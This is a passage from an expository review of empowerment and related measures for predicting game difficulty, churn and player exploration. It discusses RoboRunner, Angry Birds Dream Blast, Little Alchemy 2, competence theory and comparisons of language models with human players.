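Earlier research had suggested the opposite result. Guckelsberger and colleagues cite a 2013 study of manual control by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which less empowerment in an interface was associated with frustration. People generally want an ordinary interface to do what they intend with as little trouble as possible, but players have chosen to face obstacles, so they may welcome the same loss of options.

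### Would counting the gaps have worked as well?

The study met its aim of finding out whether levels with different empowerment lead to different kinds of experience, but it is weak evidence that empowerment predicts experience. Eight people are enough to discover themes but not to estimate how many players would prefer a harder level. The participants were also experienced players, mostly from games courses, and beginners might well have preferred the high-empowerment levels.

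A more serious problem is that empowerment, gap size and difficulty all changed together. The low-empowerment levels had more gaps and shorter platforms, so a designer's formula based on gaps would have ranked the levels in the same order. The study didn't compare empowerment with such a formula, so we can't say that empowerment added anything, except that the same calculation might also work in a game without gaps.

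Empowerment and difficulty would not always change together. If the whole game ran at twice the speed, the robot would pass through the same positions and have the same choices at each, so a level that scored 0.65 bits would keep that score. But the player would have half as long to react, and the level would be much harder. Testing people at several speeds would be an easy way to separate the two explanations.

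A better player model would remove some of this difference. The program could predict the exact result of every action, but participants were unsure of their timing and their judgement of distances. Modelling errors in timing and distance as noise would lower the player's empowerment. The prediction would then depend on the player's skill, as it should, but measuring that skill would require human players again.

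Averaging also hides how a level develops. A level that stays at 0.75 bits has the same mean as one that is at 0.55 for the first half and 0.95 for the second. The uneven level might stop many players before they reach its easy half. Guckelsberger and colleagues noticed that experiences varied strongly within a level and planned to keep the sequence of values in later studies.

### What 95,266 players did

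Other researchers have tested predictions from artificial players on a much larger scale, without using empowerment. *Review of Intrinsic Motivation in Simulation-based Game Testing*, a 2018 survey by Roohi, Takatalo and colleagues, explains why researchers predicted difficulty first. Programs could already play many games well and imitate different levels of skill, so they could estimate whether a level was passable. Predicting other experiences requires a model of motivation or emotion, and the survey found little work on this. One of its searches, for papers on player experience, intrinsic motivation and computational models, returned 32 papers, and only two were relevant enough to include.

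In *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players*, Roohi, Relas and colleagues (2020) studied Angry Birds Dream Blast, a mobile puzzle game in which players pop groups of coloured bubbles. They had data on 95,266 players and 168 levels. They measured difficulty by pass rate, counting a player who needed three attempts as one third. They measured engagement by churn, the share of players who tried a level and then stopped playing for at least seven days.

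A neural network learned to play each level by reinforcement learning, which took about 60 hours each time. The researchers summarised its play in 16 numbers, such as how often it passed and how many moves it had left. They then fitted a simple formula to predict human pass and churn rates from these numbers.

The formula did not account for how the group of players changes as some quit. Roohi and her colleagues therefore added 2,000 simulated players, each with their own skill, persistence and tendency to get bored. A simulated player passes a level if their skill is at least as high as its difficulty, and otherwise tries again with slightly more skill. They quit if they need more attempts than their persistence allows, and may also quit from boredom after passing. Only those who stay go on to the next level.

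A second study, *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2021), improved the artificial player by combining it with MCTS. The earlier version had almost never passed the hardest levels. The researchers also took some of the statistics only from the player's best attempts, because these matched human pass rates more closely than its average performance did. The table compares the methods on levels that were not used to fit them. Errors are in percentage points, converted from the 2021 study's mean squared errors.

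| Method | Typical error in pass rate | Typical error in churn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned player and simple formula | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| The same, with simulated population | 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Simulated population, tree search and best attempts | 11.9 | 0.8 |

The simulated population mainly improved the churn predictions, and the better artificial player mainly improved the pass rates. An error of 12 percentage points is still large for fine-tuning a level, but probably small enough to pick out levels that are far too hard. Both studies covered only one game, and neither tested the predictions in design work.

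These predictions also depend more on player data than the 2020 paper's title suggests. The artificial player needs no human data, but the formula and the simulated population do, and Roohi and colleagues advise developers to collect more data and refit the population when they release new levels. The advantage over the empowerment study is that we know how large the prediction errors are.

The player data also complicate the finding that people preferred the harder levels of RoboRunner. In Angry Birds Dream Blast, levels with lower pass rates tended to lose slightly more players (a correlation of −0.14). The correlation was much stronger for players who left without completing the level (−0.59), though this is partly because fewer people complete a hard level. In later levels, a low pass rate drove fewer people away, which the researchers attribute to less persistent players having already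 left. The participants in the RoboRunner study may have resembled the players who stayed.

The two approaches could easily be combined. Researchers could calculate the average empowerment of the states the artificial player visits, add it to the other 16 numbers and see whether the prediction error falls. If it didn't, empowerment would add nothing to ordinary play statistics in that game, at least for predicting difficulty and churn.

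### Four meanings of competence

Guckelsberger and colleagues also connected empowerment to competence. Self-Determination Theory, an influential theory of motivation, lists competence as a basic need, along with autonomy and relatedness to other people. The theory holds that people seek challenges that are neither too easy nor too hard for them. This might explain why participants liked the low-empowerment levels, but that depends on what competence means.

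In *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via Computational Modelling*, Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) find at least three meanings of competence in the theory's main texts. They use a small mathematical model to show that optimal challenge makes sense only for some of these meanings. For example, the easiest level should best satisfy the need for competence if competence means doing well at a task, because the player always succeeds, but should hardly satisfy it if competence means getting better.

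*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier version of this analysis that has a fourth meaning, skill use. It matches each meaning to rewards that researchers have used to train artificial agents.

| Meaning of competence | What the person notices | Example of a matching reward |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Their action has a consequence, intended or not | The size of the change the agent causes, with less reward for familiar states |
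| Skill use | They have a chance to use a skill, or are using one | How clearly the outcome reveals which skill the agent used |
| Task performance | They are doing well at something they set out to do | How close the agent is to its goal |
| Capacity growth | They are gaining skills or getting better at one | How quickly the agent's success rate changes |

The reward for effectance is

$$R = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}},$$

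where $\phi$ describes the parts of the state that the agent can influence and $N$ counts its visits to the new state. A change that earns 1 point on the first visit earns half a point on the fourth and a tenth of a point on the hundredth. This would fit a player who enjoys jumping on an empty platform for a moment and then gets bored.

Lintunen and colleagues use methods based on empowerment as examples of skill use, and partly of capacity growth, but not of effectance, the row the 2017 study would suggest. There is a good reason to separate empowerment from effectance, because effectance concerns what a player's actions have just done, while empowerment concerns what they could do. On a long platform in RoboRunner, the player could jump at any moment and so had high empowerment, but several participants just waited. In the levels with low empowerment, they had to act all the time, so they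 may have felt more effectance.

Capacity growth suggests another way to predict which levels people will enjoy. A system called CURIOUS, which learns to move objects with a robot arm, chooses what to practise from its recent progress. If $LP_i$ is the recent change in its success rate on task $i$, it chooses that task with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|},$$

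where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\varepsilon$ sets how often it chooses at random. Suppose an artificial player's success rate rises from 95 to 100 per cent on an easy level, rises from 20 to 50 per cent on a harder one and stays at zero on an impossible one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would choose the easy level 16 per cent of the time, the harder one 80 per cent and the impossible one 3 per cent. This would agree with the participants who preferred the low levels and talked about getting better, but nobody appears to have tried it on RoboRunner. Lintunen and colleagues ran no experiments and call for tests with both people and machines.

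Such tests would need a suitable questionnaire. Deterding and colleagues examined three widely used ones and found that most of the items about competence concern performance, such as "I was pretty skilled at this activity". Only one concerns learning new skills, and none is directly about whether the person's actions had an effect. Players might therefore report more competence in the high levels of RoboRunner because they fell less often, even if they felt more effective and learned more in the low ones.

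In 2017, Guckelsberger and colleagues planned to record people playing several kinds of game, calculate empowerment from the recordings and compare it with the players' ratings. No such study appears to have followed, although Guckelsberger's 2025 CV lists a current doctoral project on modelling users through intrinsic motivation. The larger studies of empowerment in human play examine what people choose to try rather than how a level feels to them.

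## What players of Little Alchemy 2 choose to try

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) covers 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game about combining elements to make new ones. It is a much larger study than the one with RoboRunner. Players looked for combinations that would work, and they also favoured those likely to produce elements with many further uses. Brändle and colleagues call this a drive for empowerment, but they measure it by counting elements and not in bits, which limits how far the finding applies to companions and adversaries.

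### Few pairs work

A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements two at a time. Water and fire make steam, for example, and two villages make a city. Each new element joins the player's inventory and becomes an ingredient for others. The inventory can grow to 720 elements.

All ten possible pairs of the four starting elements work, but the share that works falls as the player collects more elements. A player with 100 elements has 5,050 pairs to choose from. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, count 259,560 pairs in the whole game, of which only 3,452, or about one in 75, produce anything. A player who picked pairs at random would soon fail nearly every time. People do better because the recipes roughly follow everyday knowledge.

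The players made 4,691,033 attempts, or about 159 each. The record lists each player's attempts in order, so researchers can compare them with what different kinds of player would have done.

### Three ways to pick a pair

The simplest player model chooses at random. A second model prefers elements that the player has rarely used. Pan and colleagues compute this preference, which they call uncertainty, as

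$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}},$$

where $T$ is the total number of attempts and $t_e$ is how often the player has chosen element $e$. After 100 attempts, an element that the player has never used has a value of 2.15, and one that they have used nine times has a value of 0.68.

The third model prefers pairs that should open up further combinations. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, reuse this model from the 2023 study and give its formula for combining elements $e_1$ and $e_2$:

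$$E(e_1, e_2) = P(\text{success} \mid e_1, e_2)\sum_r P(r \mid e_1, e_2)\,E(r).$$

Here $r$ is an element that the pair might produce. $E(r)$ is the number of different elements that $r$ can help to make, or zero if the player already owns $r$. The program gets the probabilities from training before the game starts and updates them as the player learns. Once the player has tried a pair, its value is zero, whether or not it produced anything.

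Elements can differ widely in $E(r)$. According to Pan and colleagues, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Suppose a player has made 100 attempts and is considering the three pairs below. The chances of success and the third result are invented. A pair's uncertainty is the sum of its two elements' values.

| Pair | Chance of success | Result if it works | Further elements | Uncertainty | Count-based empowerment |
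|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar elements | 10% | Human | 83 | 1.36 | **8.3** |
| Two other familiar elements | **90%** | Alien | 1 | 1.36 | 0.9 |
| Two unused elements | 5% | Some other element | 10 | **4.29** | 0.5 |

A player who cares most about the chance of making a human picks the first pair, although it will probably fail. Someone who only wants the next attempt to succeed picks the second, and someone who prefers little-used elements picks the third.

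Real players aren't this consistent, so the model turns values into probabilities. The probability of choosing pair $c$ is proportional to $\exp(E(c)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 5, the player in the example would choose the first pair 70 per cent of the time, the second 16 per cent and the third 15 per cent (rounded). At a temperature of 1, they would almost always choose the first, and at a very high temperature the choice would be nearly random.

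A model fits a player well if it gives a high probability to the choices the player made. Since people may care about both novelty and further uses, it also helps to estimate the two influences together. Pan and colleagues did this with a mixed-effects regression, which estimates each value's influence while allowing for differences between individuals. They describe people as balancing uncertainty and empowerment. This agrees with the 2023 study but isn't an independent replication, because both studies used the same players.

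Colas and colleagues describe the empowerment model as the best predictor of people's choices in the game. This is a modest distinction, because players have thousands of pairs to choose from, and the best of several models can still usually be wrong about which pair a player will try next.

### How would a player know that humans are useful?

The formula takes $E(r)$ from the game's real list of recipes, which a new player hasn't seen. Using it therefore assumes that players know a human has 83 uses and an alien only one. This is somewhat plausible, because most people would guess that a human has more uses than an alien in a game about the everyday world, though the guess depends on knowing what the words and pictures mean.

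Brändle and colleagues tested this with a version of the game whose elements had no recognisable meaning. The preference for empowering elements disappeared. They conclude that people use their knowledge of the world to work out which elements will be useful.

The altered game also makes it unlikely that players only seemed to prefer elements with many uses because they came across them more often. These elements are central in the network of recipes, so a player might run into them more often without looking for them. If that were the whole explanation, the apparent preference should have remained when the meaning was removed.

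Players may also follow meaning for its own sake, which is harder to rule out. Someone may try to make a human because humans are interesting, or more familiar than obsidian, without thinking about what a human can be combined with. Removing the meaning would remove this preference too, so a better test would keep the names and swap the recipes, giving aliens 83 uses and humans one. Players who wanted more combinations should gradually turn to aliens, while those who simply liked humans should keep trying to make them.

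### Is it a drive or a plan?

Brändle and colleagues treat success as an external reward and empowerment as an intrinsic motivation alongside it. But the object of the game is to discover new elements, and an element with many uses helps players do that. A player who cared only about their final total would also want to make a human early on, just as someone who wants to be rich may take a badly paid job that leads to better ones.

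The meaningless version doesn't separate these two readings either. If players can't recognise the elements, a long-term planner can't tell which ones will be useful later, so the planner's preference would disappear just as an intrinsic preference would.

Telling players that they had one attempt left would help distinguish the two motives. Players who valued an element's further uses only as a means to a higher total should then switch to the pair most likely to succeed, which in the table is the pair that makes an alien. Players who wanted possibilities for their own sake might still try for the human.

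Both motives lead to the same choices while there is plenty of game left, so a game companion that only needs to predict the player often doesn't have to distinguish between them. It does have to near the end, or in a game with a fixed goal.

### Counting uses and measuring control

When nothing happens by chance, channel capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. The Little Alchemy measure also counts outcomes, but it leaves out the logarithm and differs in several other ways.

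The count $E(r)$ doesn't depend on what the player can do now. A player who has just made the element "human" may own only three of the elements it combines with. Empowerment with a lookahead of one would include only the results available from the current inventory, while $E(r)$ for "human" is 83 whatever else the player owns.

The count also drops to zero once the player has the element, so the measure favors new elements and is closer to curiosity than ordinary empowerment is. An element's uses are still valuable to the player after they make it, but making it again scores zero.

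Leaving out the logarithm can also change which choice is better. Suppose a player can already make 20 different elements with the next combination. One pair is certain to produce an element with 15 further uses, and another has a 25 per cent chance of producing a human, which has 83. Counting uses favours the second pair, with an expected 20.75 against 15. In bits, assuming that every further use is available at once and none overlap, the certain pair raises the player's empowerment from $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ to $\log_2 35 = 5.13$, a gain of 0.81. The human would add 2.36 bits, but at a 25 per cent chance the expected gain is 0.59, so the certain pair is better.

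The biggest difference is that Little Alchemy 2 has nothing like slippery ice, which *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) uses as an example of low empowerment. An agent on ice can't control where it will end up. In Little Alchemy 2, the same pair of elements always gives the same result, so the probabilities in the formula describe the player's uncertainty, not randomness in the game. Players also can't be trapped or killed, and no other character can take away their options.

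The 2023 finding is therefore reasonable evidence that people seek out possibilities in a game that rewards discovery. It gives some support to the proposal that the 2018 adversary should expect its player to seek empowerment. It doesn't show that people want somebody else to increase their options, or that they avoid places where their actions are unreliable, and accounting for that unreliability is much of what channel capacity contributes to the dungeon games. It also doesn't contradict the preference for low-empowerment levels in RoboRunner, because fewer options there meant more dangerous jumps, while a failed combination in Little Alchemy 2 only uses up an attempt.

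### Language models play the same game

Researchers had already used the game's recipes to study language models. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a text version in which groups of models try to discover as many items as they can. Pan and colleagues compared individual models with the human players, testing GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received the rules, its current inventory and a history of its attempts, and answered with a pair of elements.

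Only o1 discovered more elements than people did. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level, while GPT-4o and both Llama models found fewer. According to the regression, these weaker models chose mainly by uncertainty and used empowerment less than people did.

Making the models' answers more random helped only a little. The models repeated fewer failed pairs, but most of the new pairs failed too. Pan and colleagues also told GPT-4o to reason step by step, avoid repetition and look for elements that would open up new possibilities. It then averaged 43 elements, which was not a significant improvement (p = 0.304). But they ran each setting only five times, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

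One attempt by DeepSeek-R1 illustrates the difference between a plausible guess and a search for empowerment. After reviewing its inventory and many earlier failures, the model proposed combining a city with water because the two might make a port or a harbour. The combination failed. The reasoning text covers whether the pair would work and what it might produce, but not what a harbour would be useful for. The text also mentions that "continent" is a big element that might combine with others, but the model chose a different pair.

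The models might have memorised recipes from the internet. DeepSeek-R1 was clearly guessing in this transcript, but we can't tell from its guesses whether o1, which scored highest, was exploring better or remembering more. The version of the game without recognisable elements would be a good check.

The regression's empowerment measure also partly reflects how well an element has worked so far. Pan and colleagues start with the 2023 study's values, then raise an element's value after it takes part in a new discovery and lower it after a failure. A player who kept reusing an element because it had worked before could therefore seem to be seeking empowerment without considering the element's future uses. The same measure applies to people and models, so the difference between them is probably real, but part of it may be a difference in how they respond to success.

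### Did the models decide too early?

Pan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the larger Llama model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activity down into simpler features, to find the layer where each quantity was easiest to detect. This was layer 1 for the model's choice, layer 2 for uncertainty and layer 72 for empowerment. They infer that the model chooses before it has taken empowerment into account, which is what "too fast" in their title means.

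The order is suggestive, but a correlation at an early layer doesn't prove that the decision was final there. When Pan and colleagues changed the uncertainty features even slightly, the model's performance collapsed. This may mean that uncertainty is essential for choosing a pair, or only that disturbing a model's first layers disrupts all the later ones. They acknowledge that the cause needs further investigation.

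The comparison of reasoning texts fits their explanation somewhat better. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly revisited combinations and past attempts, while GPT-4o reasoned briefly and in less detail. The two models trained to reason at length, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did better than the others, but it is less certain that they did so by using more empowerment. The appendix to the study's first version lists DeepSeek-R1's reliance on each strategy as "stronger/weaker", without specifying which.

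Pan and colleagues presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, but the models date from 2024 and January 2025. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with current models in Little Alchemy 2. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) comes closest, but it uses a different alchemy game, in which potions need two or four ingredients in the right order and some potions can be ingredients in others. The study reports that language models and people choose different goals. This finding is about what they decide to make, not which pair they try next.

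### Simulated players and further studies of people

In 2026, Colas and colleagues put Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash into the original game to find good rules for sharing discoveries within a group. Their main simulated players followed the 2023 empowerment model, in groups of ten with 150 attempts each. A language model wrote and revised programs that decided which player to tell about which past combination. With the best program, groups discovered 37 per cent more elements than with the best standard method. The gain vanished when the program shared at the same times with the same players but picked the information at random.

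Programs found this way also worked with other kinds of player, including ones run by Gemini. A game companion could likewise tell a player about a combination just when it would help. However, no people took part, so the 37 per cent figure depends on how well the empowerment model represents human players. The simulated players also had a fixed 50 per cent chance of using an element they had just heard about, but real players might ignore such tips or resent them.

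*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* compares how children and adults explore in Little Alchemy, building on earlier evidence that children are more drawn to uncertainty. If children choose differently, a companion that assumed every player was seeking empowerment would predict some age groups better than others. But the evidence on children is mixed. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* cites a study by Yiu and colleagues in which both children and adults used empowerment as a clue to what causes what.

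The same paper cites Melnikoff and colleagues, who found that adults maximised empowerment and that doing so was associated with flow. RoboRunner players, however, described flow in the levels with less empowerment. Both results can be true if flow depends on how well people use the control they have, while a level's average empowerment measures how much control it offers them.

Brändle has since studied what else draws people to games. In a talk summary for the 2025 workshop IMOL, she describes a second project, which examined players' preferences in three large sets of game data. It found signs that people prefer games in which they are making progress in learning, and that two other factors influence their preferences. A player model based on empowerment alone would leave these factors out.
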